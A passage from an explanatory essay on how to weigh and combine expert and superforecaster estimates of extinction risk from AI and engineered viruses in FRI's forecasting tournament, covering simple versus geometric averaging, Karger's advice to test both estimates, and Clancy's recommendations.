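The evidence in this section could justify weights of at most about 3 to 1. That ratio matches Clancy's confidence in the superforecasters on biological risk, and it is in the middle of the range that the AI outcomes support if those outcomes count as one surprise.

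The method of averaging matters about as much as the weights. With equal weights, switching from the simple average to the geometric mean lowers the combined forecast from 1.69% to 1.07%. Keeping the simple average but tripling the superforecasters' weight lowers it to 1.04%.

The simple average suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right but doesn't know which. It stays close to the higher estimate unless the weight on that estimate is tiny. With Clancy's 3-to-1 odds, the average annual chance of extinction from engineered viruses would be about 0.0058%, which is 36 times the figure from the group he prefers. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are estimating the same thing, with errors as likely to be a factor of three too high as a factor of three too low. But it is very sensitive to tiny answers. In a geometric mean of individual odds, any one of the participants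 who answered exactly zero would make the result zero.

Karger objects to averaging for a different reason. The right answer may lie outside the range of the two groups' estimates, so no weighted average of them would be correct. People may be unable to tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a million or from 1%, in which case both groups' estimates could be far too high.

The groups may also be unrepresentative. Karger says the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours on a tournament, though he isn't very concerned because the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. The gap would probably have been wider if the missing experts and superforecasters had joined.

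### Judging the arguments instead

Those three superforecasters had decided the matter on its merits before hearing from the experts. Some who did take part were just as unwilling to defer to experts. Karger describes debates in which an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Karger says he holds his own beliefs about these risks strongly and that the tournament didn't change them much.

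The forecasts suggest that many other participants trusted their own judgement too. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views, but they report that the experts' median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If each side had given the other's first estimate as much weight as its own, both would have ended at 3.25% by a simple average, or about 1.8% by the geometric mean of odds. The experts finished within that range, while the superforecasters moved slightly further below it.

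This doesn't prove that the experts deferred. Karger points out that news about AI during those months may have reassured them, and about half the experts dropped out of the tournament, which alone could have changed the median.

The arguments about AI risk are worth judging directly because they are at least about what advanced AI would do, and the questions resolved so far provide little evidence about that. Someone who can follow the arguments may learn more from an hour studying why AI might develop dangerous goals than from looking at more Brier scores.

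Well-informed people have already tried this and reached very different conclusions. In FRI's 2023 collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants studied each other's arguments for weeks, and the sceptics finished at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%. A newcomer who repeats the exercise will probably end up near whichever view they found natural at the start. Clancy can't use this approach, because he doesn't think he can evaluate the arguments.

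People can also easily mistake keeping their existing opinion for judging the arguments. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, says she would have expected to trust the superforecasters. When she saw that their estimates of some risks were lower than her own, she wanted to give the experts more weight, which made her suspicious of herself. People can misuse weights in the same way, by picking the ones that produce the number they already believed. Choosing the weights before looking at the estimates would help, but most people who follow the subject have already seen the XPT estimates.

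### Karger's alternative

Karger doesn't say which group deserves more weight. He advises people to try both groups' estimates and see whether their decision changes. If it does, he says they should be less confident in the decision, and otherwise they needn't choose between the groups. Rodriguez objects in the interview that people sometimes have to put a single number into a calculation, but Karger still thinks the uncertainty is the most useful thing to take from the tournament.

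How large the disagreement is depends on the decision the forecasts are used for. In a cost-benefit analysis, the expected damage from AI extinction is about eight times as high with the experts' 3% estimate as with the superforecasters' 0.38%, so Karger thinks ratios matter most there. A government that wants to keep the risk of AI catastrophe below 5% should look at percentage points instead. The risk is already below that limit if the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% is right, but the government needs to cut it by more than half if the experts' 12% is right.

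A programme that cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth would lower it by 0.038 percentage points on the superforecasters' estimate and by 0.3 points on the experts'. Both estimates support the programme if it is cheap enough to be worthwhile for a reduction of 0.02 points, but neither supports it if its cost would require a reduction of a full point.

Between those extremes, the weights can matter. Suppose the programme needs to achieve at least 0.1 points. The experts' estimate meets that threshold, but the superforecasters' doesn't. With equal weights, the simple average and the geometric mean both meet it, though the geometric mean only just does. If superforecasters count three times as much as experts, the simple average still barely meets it, at 0.104 points, but the geometric mean falls short, at 0.064. No existing track record is precise enough to settle a decision that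 close.

Clancy also doesn't base his recommendation on the weights alone. He multiplies the 25% chance that the experts are right by a 50% chance that the pace of science can still affect the danger, and by another 50% chance that faster science wouldn't bring protection sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He admits that the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he distrusts calculations that apply his model so far outside historical experience. So he recommends speeding up science and reducing biological risk as separate goals, which makes the choice between the groups less important.

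When the interview came out in September 2024, FRI had not yet scored the tournament. Karger correctly expected the results to be "muddled", with superforecasters better on some questions and experts better on others, perhaps including the ones about AI. He also expected that the scores might be little evidence of who was right, because the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who disagree about the long run can agree about the next two years.
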